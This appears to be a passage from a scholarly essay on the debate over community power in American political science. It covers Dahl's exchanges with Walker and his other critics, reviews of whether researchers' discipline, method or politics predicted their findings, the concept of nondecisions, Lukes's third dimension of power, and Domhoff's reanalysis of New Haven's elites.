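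The city's poor failed the same tests. They gave no orders and blocked little, and none of the main decision-makers came from low-income groups, Black or white. Yet Dahl did not conclude that the poor were powerless, because he thought most citizens had indirect influence. Parenti asked why officials might anticipate the wishes of voters but not those of businessmen.

Wolfinger answered that this was unfair, because Dahl had not confined indirect influence to the poor. Wolfinger had also observed Mayor Lee and his chief lieutenants directly, and had seen Lee's constant concern with the next election. His observations support Dahl on the influence of voters, but they do not settle Parenti's question. A mayor can worry about voters and investors at the same time, and a decision to leave investors alone produces little that an observer could see.

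### Dahl's reply to Walker

Dahl's answer, *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"* (1966), followed Walker's article in the same issue. He objected first to the label "elitist", which he thought pejorative and inaccurate. Walker had applied it to more than a dozen writers, and Dahl could find no doctrine that they all shared except a belief in representative government. If the test was whether a writer thought leaders had great weight in modern states, then Jefferson, Lenin, Mills and Walker himself would count as elitists.

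Dahl's main complaint was that Walker had mistaken explanation for approval. Researchers, including Walker's own colleagues at Michigan, had found that many adults barely took part in politics, and Dahl argued that political scientists who accepted this evidence had to explain it. Surveys also suggested that many Americans were only weakly committed to free speech, yet courts and governments often protected it. Dahl wanted to know how this happened, and he thought Walker had read his attempt to explain it as a defence of the status quo.

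Dahl also checked Walker's evidence. Walker had cited a whole chapter by Bernard Berelson and his colleagues, without giving a page, for the claim that elitist theorists thought democracy depended on widespread apathy. Another sentence in Walker's evidence came from a fellow critic of the elitists, not from anyone Walker was attacking. These objections are sound. But the lines from Berelson that Dahl quoted in reply include the remark that some people's lack of interest "is not without its benefits" and a warning that extreme interest might end in fanaticism. They are milder than Walker's paraphrase but tend in the same direction. Dahl did not address the passage from Milbrath.

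In 1966 Dahl called rates of participation in the United States "deplorably low", especially among those who took part least. Ten years earlier, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory*, he had listed eight conditions for a perfect democracy and written that no organisation of more than a handful of people had ever met them. He used the word "polyarchy" for real political systems that meet the conditions to a relatively high degree. His guess in 1966, "supported by some data", was that the United States would rank well down a list of democracies measured in this way.

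Walker had speculated that high rates of crime or suicide might be connected with low rates of voting, both being outlets for the same frustration. Dahl asked a colleague, Edward Tufte, to compare the states. States with higher turnout tended to have slightly higher suicide rates, the opposite of what Walker had guessed. The correlation was 0.24 for presidential elections and 0.34 for elections in other years. The comparison could not settle the question, since state figures do not show which individuals vote. Dahl thought official crime figures were too unreliable to provide much of a test of the link between crime and voting.

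Dahl conceded in a footnote that he and others might recently have paid too much attention to the conditions of democratic stability and too little to those of democratic change. In the text he agreed that social movements deserved study, but he thought it too early to tell whether the civil rights movement would receive much professional attention, and guessed that this would depend on how long the movement lasted. By then Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act. The passage seems to support Walker's point about what political scientists noticed.

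### Was the description neutral?

In *Polyarchy & Participation*, Richard Krouse (1982) later weighed Dahl's defence and judged the critics "substantially correct, though not always for the right reasons". He accepted that an author may describe a system without endorsing it, and that Dahl's account was more defensible than Schumpeter's. But he found open approval in the *Preface*. Dahl said there that he would not judge whether the American system was desirable, then repeated for the third time that any active and legitimate group could probably make itself heard at some stage of a decision, and added that this was "no mean thing".

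Krouse thought the problem lay in the choices that Dahl presented, and not just in the praise in his closing chapter, which might have been a lapse. Dahl contrasted government by a minority (dictatorship) with government by minorities (polyarchy). A much more democratic polyarchy would be a third possibility, but Dahl's early theory tended to exclude it. He suspected that the least active citizens were also the most authoritarian, so drawing them into politics might weaken agreement on the rules and eventually destroy polyarchy. He also held that most people by nature prefer their private lives to politics, which leaves little reason to hope that they would learn from taking part.

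If dictatorship is the only alternative considered, polyarchy looks good even without explicit praise. Krouse called this a "built-in value slope". This argument is stronger than the charge of covert propaganda because it does not depend on Dahl's motives and anyone can check it against the text. But if wider participation really does bring authoritarians into politics and bring down elected governments, then Dahl was right to leave out the more democratic option, and the slope only reflects the facts. Dahl thought Weimar Germany was an example, since turnout there rose rapidly in the years before Hitler. One country's collapse is weak evidence for a general rule, and Dahl himself denied in 1966 that high participation necessarily leads to instability.

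### Where the Cold War comes in

Dahl's reply to Walker explicitly mentions the Soviet Union, which the opening of *Who Governs?* does not. He named Russia, Italy, Germany and Spain as countries where popular government had failed to emerge or survive. He thought nobody who remembered these failures would scoff at people who studied stability. Compared with the dictatorships that followed, he wrote, "even the worst polyarchy will seem like the promised land".

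This is as close as Dahl came to defending the American system of government against the Soviet one. But three of his four examples were fascist or Nazi dictatorships, and the United States had fought two of them. He feared dictatorship in general. Scholars of his generation had that fear well before the Cold War, which gave them another reason for it.

The pluralists also saw a threat at home in McCarthyism, the campaign against supposed communists named after Senator Joseph McCarthy. Walker pointed out that Truman, Key and Dahl had based their trust in leaders mainly on two studies. Samuel Stouffer's *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties* (1955) used national surveys and dealt only with McCarthyism, and the other study covered attitudes in two small cities. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, from whom Walker had borrowed the phrase "elitist theory of democracy", also wrote often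 about Hitler and McCarthy. The Cold War did shape these writers' theory, but partly by turning them against the most vocal anti-communists at home, whose popular movement had made them wary of the American public.

The Caucus looked for more direct connections and found some. According to *The Political and Intellectual Origins of New Political Science*, its members learned that officers of the American Political Science Association had ties to Operations and Policy Research, which the CIA funded, and that the association's treasurer had indirectly received CIA money. Other political scientists did research for the Defense Department on subjects such as fighting insurgents.

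These revelations damaged the association's claim to stand outside politics, especially as its officials had used that claim to stop a debate on Vietnam. They do not implicate the New Haven study. The people and projects involved belonged mostly to the study of foreign affairs, and the account does not connect the agency to Dahl, his assistants or their fieldwork. The account also appeared in the Caucus's own journal, whose readers were probably already sympathetic to its argument.

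### The politics of Hunter, Mills and Dahl

If political commitments make research suspect, the egalitarian commitments of Hunter and Mills make their work suspect too. Hunter's years in welfare work in Atlanta gave him contacts and knowledge that most sociologists lacked, but may also have given him grievances.

Mills was the more openly political. In 1959 he attacked the "unexamined conservatism" of the behavioral scientists, a criticism the Caucus took up. In 1960 he published *Listen, Yankee*, a defence of the Cuban revolution in the voice of a Cuban revolutionary. The FBI kept a file on him, though he remained a professor at Columbia until his death in 1962. *Listen, Yankee* came out four years after *The Power Elite*, so it cannot show what Mills believed while researching the earlier book, though it does suggest he had strong views.

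The next generation of critics was no more detached. Gitlin (1972) wrote of "the patent failure of the political system". The Caucus's constitution committed it to making the study of politics "relevant to the struggle for a better world". Parenti set out to study power from below in Newark, and Wolfinger pointed out that organisers from Students for a Democratic Society had created the neighbourhood group Parenti chose. At most 150 residents had joined in its activities over thirty months. Parenti could still have been right about how Newark's officials treated them.

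Members of the Caucus also said that they suffered for their politics, though accusations of blacklisting remain unproven. The 1969 election provides better evidence of hostility. A committee opposed to the Caucus wrote to every member of the association, asking them to vote against two candidates for its council, Henry Kariel and Lewis Lipsitz. It argued that they would represent the Caucus and politicise the profession, although the association's own nominating committee had also chosen both men. James Prothro, a colleague of Lipsitz's, compared the letter to a last-minute smear in ward politics. Kariel won a seat and Lipsitz did not.

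Dahl's record suggests that he was not an apologist for the American system. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on socialist programmes and democratic politics. In *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953), he and Charles Lindblom argued that legal rights alone do not give citizens an equal opportunity to act in politics, because that opportunity also depends on income, wealth and education. In *Who Governs?* he denied that the end of elite rule in New Haven had produced "rule by the people". In 1965 he asked whether a believer in democracy could "remain satisfied with the American political system simply because it is not an oligarchy".

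This evidence has limits too. A dissertation's subject does not prove its author's allegiance, and people change their minds in twenty years. Walker noticed that Dahl's position on participation seemed to have shifted towards greater reliance on leaders between the 1953 book and *Who Governs?*. Dahl and Lindblom both became more critical of American pluralism later, but that does not show what Dahl thought in New Haven. The 1965 remark is the most useful evidence because it dates from the years when critics were calling Dahl complacent.

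### Bias, usefulness and truth

To show that a researcher was biased, one must show that he treated similar evidence differently depending on whom it favoured. Knowing how he voted is not enough. The double standard Parenti alleged is the best candidate, since it concerns how Dahl and Polsby handled the influence of businessmen compared with that of the poor. If Parenti was right, either the evidence that businessmen did not run New Haven or the evidence for the influence of the poor was weaker than Dahl thought, but it would not follow that businessmen ran the city. Similarly, Hunter's sympathy with the people who had no say in Atlanta is a reason to check his interviews, but the bankers may still have run the city.

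The claim that pluralism served the status quo is about pluralism's effects on readers, so it does not depend on Dahl's intentions or on whether his findings were true. Even if New Haven had no ruling clique, a mayor could quote Dahl accurately to tenants losing their homes to redevelopment, which might discourage them from organising. A theory of elite rule can have the same effect on someone who hears that bankers decide everything and stays at home on election day. Research on concentrated power had the opposite effect when civil rights activists used it to choose targets for pickets.

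To establish the charge, the critics needed to show who had used pluralism, on whom, and with what result, but they mostly offered close readings of the books. Walker reported that the revisers worried Americans might become needlessly anxious or cynical about their democracy. That worry may have given them a motive to reassure people, but it doesn't show that anyone was reassured. The effect on political scientists is easier to document. Many of them overlooked social movements until the movements were on television, and Walker's explanation, that their theory had taught them to expect a passive public, is plausible.

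Whether the findings were false depends on the city and the finding. Both sides agreed that very few citizens took a direct part in decisions, and the critics relied on this. Polsby's view that most of the communities researchers had studied were "relatively healthy political organisms", whose quiet citizens had no proven grievances, has aged badly. He published it in 1963, and riots broke out in the Watts district of Los Angeles in 1965. Clarence Stone's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2009) found a related assumption in *Who Governs?* itself. Dahl believed that all the major groups in New Haven shared a basic set of beliefs, and pluralists worried that a fragmented city would get nothing done, rather than that somebody would dominate it. A researcher who assumes agreement in advance will tend to interpret silence as consent.

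But an assumption can be wrong without being a political bias. If Dahl missed some of the influence of business because it left no decision to record, a socialist who used his method would have missed it too. An error about what the poor wanted also does not show that the Economic Notables controlled the mayor. Walker offered no new evidence about New Haven, and his argument about standards did not need any. To show that Dahl was wrong about the city, someone had to go back to its records, as Domhoff did in the 1970s.

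## Did researchers' politics or training predict what they found?

The critics of the mid-1960s mostly looked for bias by reading a few well-known books closely, while other social scientists looked for it across the whole literature. By then researchers had published studies of power in dozens of American towns, so a reviewer could list the studies, note each one's discipline and method, and check whether these predicted the result.

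The reviewers wanted to explain why sociologists usually reported that a few people held most of the power in a town, while political scientists usually reported that many groups shared it. Both sides had noticed this pattern, and Bachrach and Baratz opened "Two Faces of Power" with it in 1962. Differences between towns could explain the pattern by themselves only if the two disciplines happened to study different kinds of town.

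### Treating the studies as data

The sociologist John Walton compared 33 studies of 55 communities in two 1966 reviews, one in the *American Journal of Sociology* and one in the *American Sociological Review*. Researchers who asked informants about reputations tended to find concentrated power, and those who reconstructed decisions tended to find dispersed power. Researchers' choice of method was associated with their discipline. On Walton's account, training influenced the choice of method, and the method influenced the finding. In *Interdisciplinary Variations in the Perception of Power*, Dickens, Lacy and colleagues (1976) inferred from this that a method would probably produce its own pattern however power was actually distributed in the town.

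Michael Aiken analysed 57 studies in 1970 and found that sociologists strongly tended to use only the reputational method. Dickens and colleagues report that the correlation between relying on that method alone and finding a "pyramidal" structure, with one small group at the top, was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that about 14 per cent of the variation in findings was associated with method. If training affected the findings only through this choice of method, its own correlation with them could not exceed 0.38, even if every sociologist and no political scientist had relied on reputations alone. Method therefore mattered, but most of the variation between studies had other sources, possibly including real differences between towns.

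Claire Gilbert of Hunter College compiled a larger dataset so that other researchers could compare the studies (Gilbert 2008, *Comparative Study of Community Power Research, 1920-1964*). It covers 166 American communities and lists, for each one, the main data collection techniques, the model of power the researcher used, the number of issues studied, and many facts about the town, from its form of government to its median income. Her own analysis, published in 1968, gave results similar to Aiken's.

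Terry Clark and three colleagues disagreed in a 1968 article in *The American Sociologist*. They considered the structure of the communities alongside discipline and method, and concluded that neither discipline nor method was related to the findings. Their approach addressed a weakness in simpler comparisons. If sociologists more often studied towns where a few people really did hold power, a reviewer who ignored differences between the towns would wrongly attribute the findings to the researchers.

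In 1970 James Curtis and John Petras surveyed the field in the journal *Human Organization*. They counted well over six hundred publications, mostly by sociologists and political scientists, but only a little over eighty systematic attempts to describe a community's whole power structure. Much of the rest was critiques of method, refinements of concepts, studies of narrower topics and reviews of other people's work. Curtis and Petras approached the field through the sociology of knowledge, which studies how people's social circumstances, including their profession, affect what they believe. They also suggested procedures for research in fields with what they called "chronic controversies".

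### Were the reviews themselves reliable?

Reviewers of much the same literature had reached opposite conclusions. In 1974 Michael Nelson addressed the underlying problem in *Social Forces*, questioning the validity of secondary analyses of community power studies. A secondary analyst classifies towns from other scholars' accounts rather than by observing them, and the results depend on those classifications.

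The two most famous studies show how uncertain the coding of a study can be. Hunter wrote of several pyramids of power in Atlanta, but a coder who relied on the publisher's description of his book would have recorded only one. Dahl found different patterns of leadership in New Haven before and after 1953, so a coder who can record only one pattern has to ignore one period or average the two.

Coding can also create the relationship the analyst is looking for. A coder who knows that a study relied on reputations, and who expects such studies to find an elite, may read every ambiguous passage as a finding that an elite exists. A common safeguard is to have two people code each study separately, without telling one of them which method it used.

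The communities are not fully independent cases either. The 33 studies Walton analyzed covered 55 communities, so some studies covered more than one. If one team applies the same method to five towns and finds an elite in each, the five cases reflect a single choice of method. They are then weaker evidence of a link between method and finding than five independent cases would be.

### Training, method and choice of city

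Even with perfect coding, reviewers would have faced a harder problem in separating the effect of discipline from the effect of method. Suppose that in twenty of forty studies sociologists asked about reputations and found an elite, and in the other twenty political scientists reconstructed decisions and found pluralism. Discipline and method would each predict the findings perfectly, so a reviewer could not tell which one mattered. Separating them requires studies in which sociologists reconstructed decisions and studies in which political scientists asked about reputations. If only four of the forty are of this kind, the answer depends on those four, and adding more studies of the usual kind would not help.

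The actual literature showed the same tendency, though less strongly, partly because each discipline had adopted its own method. Domhoff recalls that political scientists gave the reputational method its name and "heaped scorn upon it", while many sociologists used and refined it in dozens of new studies.

The disciplines also tended to define power differently. Many sociologists followed Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of getting one's way even against resistance. A person can have that chance without ever using it, and informants may know about it, so researchers who start from Weber's definition have good reason to ask about reputations. Dahl defined power by its effect, as the extent to which one person can get another to do something he would not otherwise do. Researchers who start from this definition have good reason to reconstruct decisions and look for the effect there.

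Sociologists and political scientists also made different assumptions about towns. Dickens and colleagues point out that sociologists tend to see a community as something that outlasts its members, so they presume that a stable structure of power holds it together. Robert Lynd, co-author of the Middletown books, wrote that organised power exists "always and everywhere". Hunter called such assumptions "self-evident propositions" and described them as a backdrop to his fieldwork. Polsby held that a researcher could not justify any presumption about the structure of power. Hunter therefore began by looking for the members of a power structure, while Polsby first wanted evidence that one existed.

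It is therefore misleading to treat every effect of method as bias. Anton (1963), in *Power, Pluralism, and Local Politics*, argued that the results differed because each method rested on its own assumptions about what was being studied. The reputational school, based mainly in sociology, treated the community as a system of action and examined the roles involved in setting its policies. On this view, Hunter and Dahl could both have described their cities accurately while describing different things. A reviewer who lists both results under "power structure" assumes that they answer the same question.

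Choice of city is the easiest of the rival explanations to check, because the census provides data on the towns. *Community structure and leadership structure*, a 1972 University of Houston thesis, compared 39 communities, partly repeating two earlier analyses, and confirmed that larger populations went with more decentralised leadership. So if sociologists had preferred small towns, they would have found more concentrated power for that reason alone. But the thesis also concluded that demographic characteristics were generally poor predictors of leadership, and that earlier research had perhaps overemphasised them. A town's size explains some of the variation, but a reviewer could not predict a study's result from census data. Other differences between towns, such as whether they had one strong party or two, are harder to code.

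The best way to separate these explanations was to study the same town with different researchers or methods. In 1970 the sociologist Norman Denzin recommended that every research project use three methods of data collection, to offset the researcher's own background. If one team had used all three methods in the same town and found an elite from the reputational answers but not from the decisions, neither the town nor the team's training could have caused the difference. Today some experimenters give many teams the same data, which isolates the effect of the analysts' choices. Reviews of finished studies cannot do either, because each researcher had already chosen a town and a method.

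### What about political outlook?

The political scientist David Ricci made the strongest claim for the influence of researchers' politics. He argued that sociologists, anthropologists and political scientists had conflicting outlooks, which made them satisfied or dissatisfied with society and so determined the shape of their research. Those who wanted to portray politics unfavourably would choose to study reputations or positions, and those who wanted to defend it would choose to study decisions. In Ricci's account, outlook largely determined both discipline and method.

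This is plausible, and it would produce the pattern Walton found. But training alone would produce the same pattern, even if no one wanted to defend or attack anything. A graduate student in political science learns to reconstruct decisions because his teachers do it, whatever he thinks of American society. To distinguish the two explanations, a reviewer needs to know what researchers thought about politics before they chose a discipline, or at least before they chose a method. Gilbert's dataset includes the researchers' sex, the universities they attended and their motivation for the research, but its description lists no measure of their political views. The stated motivation comes closest, but it may have nothing to do with politics, as when a scholar says he studied a town because it was nearby.

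Dickens and colleagues, four researchers at the University of Kansas, noted that nobody had tested Ricci's claim systematically. They wrote sixteen statements about power in American society, based on the published debate, and asked teachers and graduate students in four departments to rate each on a five-point scale of agreement. They received 104 of 184 questionnaires back and ranked the respondents from most pluralist to most elitist.

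Of the 36 sociologists, 25 fell in the elitist half, while 22 of the 27 political scientists fell in the pluralist half. Economists and philosophers split almost evenly, with 20 in the pluralist half and 22 in the elitist half. Neither their parents' occupations nor the size of the town where they grew up predicted respondents' scores, and the researchers concluded that discipline was the best predictor they had.

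The difference between the two departments is large, but the respondents were not a random sample, and they all belonged to one university. Nearly nine in ten sociologists returned the questionnaire, but fewer than half of the political scientists did, and those who did not reply may have held different views. People in the "elitist half" were more elitist than their colleagues at Kansas, but they did not necessarily agree with Hunter.

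The scale measured what people believed about the distribution of power, and the researchers called this ideology. They borrowed a definition of ideology as a person's mental map of how things work. By that definition, a political scientist who is convinced by *Who Governs?* has acquired an ideology, though he may vote for the same party as a sociologist who rejects it. None of the background questions asked about party, voting or satisfaction with American government, so the survey could not show whether political commitments lay behind the scores. Its respondents were mostly students and did not include the researchers who had carried out the community studies.

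Training fits the results somewhat better than politics does, since the two departments that specialised in power leaned in opposite directions and the other departments did not lean either way. But students with a critical view of society may have chosen sociology because of that view. The Kansas researchers recommended following students over time to see whether their opinions changed with their training, which would have tested this directly.

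Dahl's case counts against a simple political explanation. He had written his dissertation on socialist programmes, and by Ricci's reasoning a critic of inequality should have looked for a ruling elite, yet he found none in New Haven. His views may have changed in the meantime, but anyone who claims that politics drove the findings has to account for his case. Discipline would have correctly predicted the findings of all three books, since Hunter and Mills were sociologists and Dahl was a political scientist. But three books cannot establish a rule, and sociologists such as Daniel Bell, Seymour Martin Lipset and Talcott Parsons leaned towards pluralism.

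Some critics reasoned in a circle. They classified a scholar as a defender of the system because he had reported dispersed power, then cited his politics to explain that finding. A reviewer who measured politics this way would always find that it predicted the results.

Later writers nonetheless began to cite the reviews as evidence about ideology. Hynson (1973), in *Sociology of Knowledge and Its Application for Social Sciences*, used Walton's work and a later note by S. H. Hildahl to illustrate how ideology is related to research findings. The evidence he described concerned discipline, tradition and method, which fit his definition of "ideology" as any system of belief, true or false, that arises from a social setting. But a reader who took the word in its ordinary political sense would have thought Walton had shown that researchers' politics were related to their findings, which he had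 not tested.

The reviews offer fair evidence that sociologists and political scientists tended to use different methods. Their evidence that method affected the findings is weaker and disputed, since Clark and his colleagues found no such relationship and Nelson doubted that this kind of analysis could be trusted. Political outlook may have influenced researchers' choice of discipline and method, but almost nobody measured it, so the claim that ideology drove the results remained largely untested.

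## Why did new evidence not end the dispute?

Researchers kept studying city politics through the 1960s and 1970s, and some returned to cities that others had already covered. The new studies brought the two sides closer on a few points, but the dispute was not only about facts. The sides also disagreed about what a researcher had to show and which side had to show it, so evidence that one side thought decisive often did not count for the other.

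### Dahl's test

Dahl set out his terms in 1958, three years before *Who Governs?* appeared. He defined a ruling elite as a minority whose preferences regularly prevail when people disagree about key political issues. Anyone who claimed that such a group existed had to meet three conditions:

1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of key decisions in which its preferences run against those of any other likely group.
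3. In those decisions, its preferences regularly prevail.

Suppose a researcher suspects that bankers run a city. To test this, he has to say who the bankers are and find perhaps ten important decisions on which they disagreed with the unions, the shopkeepers or the mayor. If the bankers got their way on nine, he has a good case.

Dahl also argued that three kinds of evidence do not prove that a group controls a city. A group may have the means to control the city, but its members may not agree on how to use them. It may have more influence than any other group and still lose much of the time. And it may dominate redevelopment but have no say over the schools.

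By this test neither Hunter nor Mills had proved his case, because neither had examined a range of specific decisions. Dahl said that nobody had yet examined the evidence properly, not that Hunter was wrong about Atlanta or Mills about the nation. He put the burden of proof on those who believed in a ruling elite, and asked them for clear criteria that could show they were mistaken. Without such criteria, he warned, they could always rescue the theory. If a town's visible leaders turned out not to rule it, a believer could say that hidden leaders stood behind them, and if those did not rule either, that others stood behind them in turn.

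These demands are reasonable, but they make researchers more likely to miss a ruling elite than to wrongly find one. When a researcher cannot find enough decisions of the right kind, the elite theory stays unproven, and readers easily take this to mean that no elite rules. Newton argued in *A Critique of the Pluralist Model* that the pluralists were better at disproving the elite thesis than at proving their own. For example, even if the bankers lost every fight over the schools, that would not show that ordinary parents had won.

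Dahl saw another difficulty with requiring open disagreement. An elite might influence people's opinions so strongly that nobody opposes it, which he called "false consensus". He answered that if the consensus never breaks down, no one can tell the rulers from the ruled. If it sometimes does, then at times one group will propose and veto while everyone else goes along, and researchers can find those times only by studying actual decisions.

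### Issues that never come up

Bachrach and Baratz accepted the pluralists' criticisms of Hunter and Mills, but in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) they objected that the pluralists had merely replaced one approach that settled its conclusions in advance with another.

"Two Faces of Power" gives the example of a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy of his institution at the next faculty meeting, but says nothing when the moment comes. He may be afraid of seeming disloyal, expect to be in a minority of one, or think that the administration will bury his proposal. A researcher who attends the meeting and records the votes will find no trace of his grievance, and the policy survives without the head of the institution having to defend it.

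Bachrach and Baratz used Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias" for the values, myths, rules and procedures that favour some interests over others. They wanted researchers to study this bias and who gained from it before turning to decisions.

Critics doubted that the issues Dahl chose to study in New Haven could have revealed an elite. Wealthy people who lived in the suburbs had little reason to care about the city's schools or its party nominations, so their absence from those decisions is weak evidence of what they could have done. Wolfinger later replied that about a third of the notables lived in the city, and that the Economic Notables had a stake in its politics wherever they lived, because they qualified for Dahl's list by controlling property in the city.

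Redevelopment was a better test, but the two sides interpreted the evidence differently. Mayor Lee had set up a Citizens Action Commission, a panel of prominent people, to oversee the programme, and it raised no objections to his proposals. Dahl took this as one sign among several that business did not control redevelopment. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that the commission, or the interests it represented, might be so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would object to. Wolfinger, who had watched Lee at work, answered that the mayor had won the members over and used them. He cited a later study of the city, which found that by the early 1960s the commission's reputation was somewhat tarnished because it was seen as the mayor's tool.

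The commission would have been equally quiet under either explanation. To choose between them, a researcher needs to know what Lee would have proposed if he had not had to think about businessmen, and cannot learn that from meeting minutes.

### Can anyone observe a nondecision?

Merelman thought that the neo-elitists had made their theory impossible to refute. By his account, if residents complained, neo-elitists could say that the elite had allowed a safe issue onto the agenda, and if residents did not complain, that it had kept a dangerous one off. He cited the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Dahl had made much the same charge against Hunter and Mills.

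Merelman also doubted that an elite could rule for long by keeping issues quiet. Leaders of large organisations specialise and come into conflict. Political activists tend to have stronger ideological views than their followers, so they usually want to use government for something. He added that Americans seem to admire leaders who act, though he admitted that his evidence was "only suggestive and scattered". These objections apply to a theory that elites deliberately keep issues quiet permanently, but Bachrach and Baratz did not need so strong a theory.

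Wolfinger concentrated on the practical difficulty of studying nondecisions. He wrote that by 1971 the idea was prominent in criticism of the pluralists, yet nobody had done research explicitly on it, including the two men who had introduced it. He thought it rested on unrealistic assumptions about politics and that studying it required data that were hard or impossible to get. He also thought that even the data researchers could get would not support sensible conclusions about who held power.

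In *Power and Poverty* (1970), which reported their own fieldwork, Bachrach and Baratz redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger remarked that by this definition the decision-maker commits a nondecision every time he wins. In Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They also counted a business association's warm support for racial integration, because it helped to keep moderate and militant Black residents apart. Since the category included both blocking reform and supporting it, identifying a nondecision did not show which had occurred. They also thought direct questions would be of little use, since the people involved might be unaware of what had happened or want to hide it.

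A case in Wolfinger's notes suggests that silence is not always a sign of weakness. In Seattle, the sociologist Delbert Miller had used the reputational method and found a power structure of big businessmen. He reported that the most important issue during his research was a proposed "right-to-work" law, which would have limited the power of unions to require membership. Most of the businessmen favoured the law but were afraid to say so in public, and it was defeated. Nobody would call these men powerless, yet they expected to suffer for speaking, like the professor at the faculty meeting.

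In 1975 Geoffrey Debnam argued that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to distinguish issues that somebody secretly keeps off the agenda from issues that never arise because of a community's general habits and rules. They replied in the same journal that year with *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, thirteen years after their original article.

Debnam's distinction affects what evidence a researcher needs. If a council clerk loses a petition because the mayor told him to, two people know about it and there may be a note, so a patient researcher could document this kind of nondecision. If nobody files a petition because nobody has ever heard of one succeeding, there may be no act to discover. The most promising evidence is then a comparison with a place where people did file the petition.

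Matthew Crenson tried this in a book published in the same year as Wolfinger's article. He compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both with badly polluted air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, and Gary passed one in 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, while East Chicago had several large companies. Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had fought a law in Gary, and argued that the company's reputation for power had been enough to discourage people from proposing one.

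This is much better evidence than silence in a single town, because East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done. It also shows that Wolfinger was too quick to dismiss research on the subject. But two towns can differ in many ways. Perhaps people in Gary cared more about jobs and thought the law might threaten them. If so, the delay might have reflected what they wanted, although their dependence on one employer would still be part of the explanation.

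### Wants and real interests

Bachrach and Baratz still thought that if nobody in a community was dissatisfied, openly or in private, the researcher should presume that people agreed. Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, rejected that presumption in a short book, *Power: A Radical View* (1974).

Lukes called Dahl's view of power one-dimensional because it covered only open conflicts, and he counted the nondecision as a second dimension. He added a third, in which people have no grievance because others have shaped what they believe and want. He thought this might be the most effective use of power, since people who accept their place as natural or unchangeable do not challenge it.

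When no one complains, a researcher needs another reason to say that power is at work. Lukes appealed to people's real interests, meaning roughly what they would choose if they could choose largely independently. A tenant who has never imagined that rents could be lower has no grievance about them, but he might have one if he had grown up in a city with rent control. Lukes needed to show what people would have wanted under other conditions and how someone had prevented them from wanting it.

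Lukes thought researchers could sometimes find evidence by looking at what subordinate people do when control over them weakens, or when they get a chance to escape. For example, many Indians of the lowest castes had converted to religions that promised equality, which suggests that they had not simply accepted the Hindu hierarchy. He also relied on Crenson's study of air pollution, since it is safe to assume that people do not want to be poisoned.

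Clean air is an easy case because hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in it. On most issues, the researcher has to decide what other people would want if they were freer, and may well conclude that they would agree with him. A pluralist could also ask why only one group should benefit from shaping opinion. Dahl had allowed that leaders shape preferences, within limits set by competition. He and Lukes therefore disagreed about how much leaders shape preferences, which evidence might in principle have settled, but neither had a way to measure it.

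### What each standard left out

A city council may never have discussed a tax on the city's biggest employer. By Dahl's standard, this silence is not evidence of the employer's power, because nobody has openly disagreed. Bachrach and Baratz would look for people who wanted the tax and kept quiet. Lukes would ask whether more people would want it if they had not heard all their lives that the employer might leave.

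Now suppose the council debates the tax and passes it over the employer's objections. Dahl would count this as a defeat for the employer and as evidence against a ruling elite. A critic could reply that the employer let the tax pass because it was small and threatened nothing important. The legal scholar Jan Deutsch, whom Wolfinger quotes, took this reasoning furthest. He argued that if an elite exists, it is presumably because the community's agenda favours it, so we should expect the elite to be largely indifferent to the outcomes of particular decisions. On that view, even if the employer lost every vote for twenty years, that would not be evidence against a ruling elite.

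Dahl's standard would miss an elite that seldom has to fight, and the critics' standard, used carelessly, would find one anywhere. To use these standards well, a critic could name beforehand the issues that mattered to the supposed elite, and a pluralist could admit that some of the issues he had studied did not matter to it. Both sides had the chance to do this in New Haven, where they even used some of the same interviews.

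### Domhoff's New Haven

In 1975 Dahl generously gave Domhoff, an open critic, transcripts of the interviews that Dahl and his assistants had conducted in the late 1950s. Domhoff added his own interviews, the papers of planners and Yale officials, and Chamber of Commerce records, and published *Who Really Rules?* in 1978. He tells the story on his website, with later additions, but this is one party's account of the dispute. Domhoff chose the excerpts, and he calls Polsby, Dahl's former student, a "hatchet man".

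He began by asking whether the city's social and business elites were the same people, a question that took up only a small part of Dahl's book. Dahl had listed 231 families as Social Notables because they attended a debutante ball at the New Haven Lawn Club in 1951, 1958 or 1959. He listed 238 people as Economic Notables: heads of the firms with the largest property holdings, anyone whose property was assessed at $250,000 or more, people who sat on several company boards, and all directors of the city's banks. Only 24 were on both lists. Wolfinger cited the figure in 1971 against critics who treated the two groups as identical.

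Domhoff kept Dahl's list of 238 but defined the upper class as the members of three social clubs: the Lawn Club, the New Haven Country Club and the Graduate Club.

| | Dahl | Domhoff |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the upper class | Guests at a debutante ball in any of three years | Members of any of three clubs |
| Size of the upper class | 231 families | About 1,350 families |
| Economic Notables who belonged to it | 24 of 238 (10 per cent) | About 102 of 238 (43 per cent) |

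The overlap grew mainly because Domhoff's upper class was almost six times as large as Dahl's. As a share of the upper class, the overlap fell slightly, from about 10 per cent to under 8. By either count, the share of Economic Notables who belonged to the upper class was many times what chance would produce, since even Domhoff's upper class was less than 1 per cent of the county's population.

Domhoff had good reasons for using clubs. An earlier study of social class in New Haven had found that club membership was the most accurate guide to a family's standing. Of the guests at the 1958 and 1959 balls, 70 per cent belonged to at least one of the three clubs, so the two definitions covered much the same social world. But nearly a third of those guests were Yale administrators or professors, who were unlikely to be on a list of businessmen. And some of the 1951 guests might have retired or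 died before Dahl compared them with business leaders of the later 1950s.

Domhoff also thought that Dahl's business list included too many minor figures, such as car dealers, motel owners and the directors of two small banks. He traced which people sat on the boards of more than one large company and found a network around the First New Haven National Bank, the city's biggest bank. Of the 238 people on Dahl's list, 139 belonged to this network, and 70 per cent of those 139 were in one of the clubs. Judging by these percentages, only about five of the other 99 were members. So the upper class did include most of the men who ran the main firms, but almost nobody else on Dahl's list.

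It is harder to say whether the 99 should count. Some were wealthy. In New Haven in 1957, property sold for about twice its assessed value, so an owner who qualified with an assessment of $250,000 held property worth about half a million dollars.

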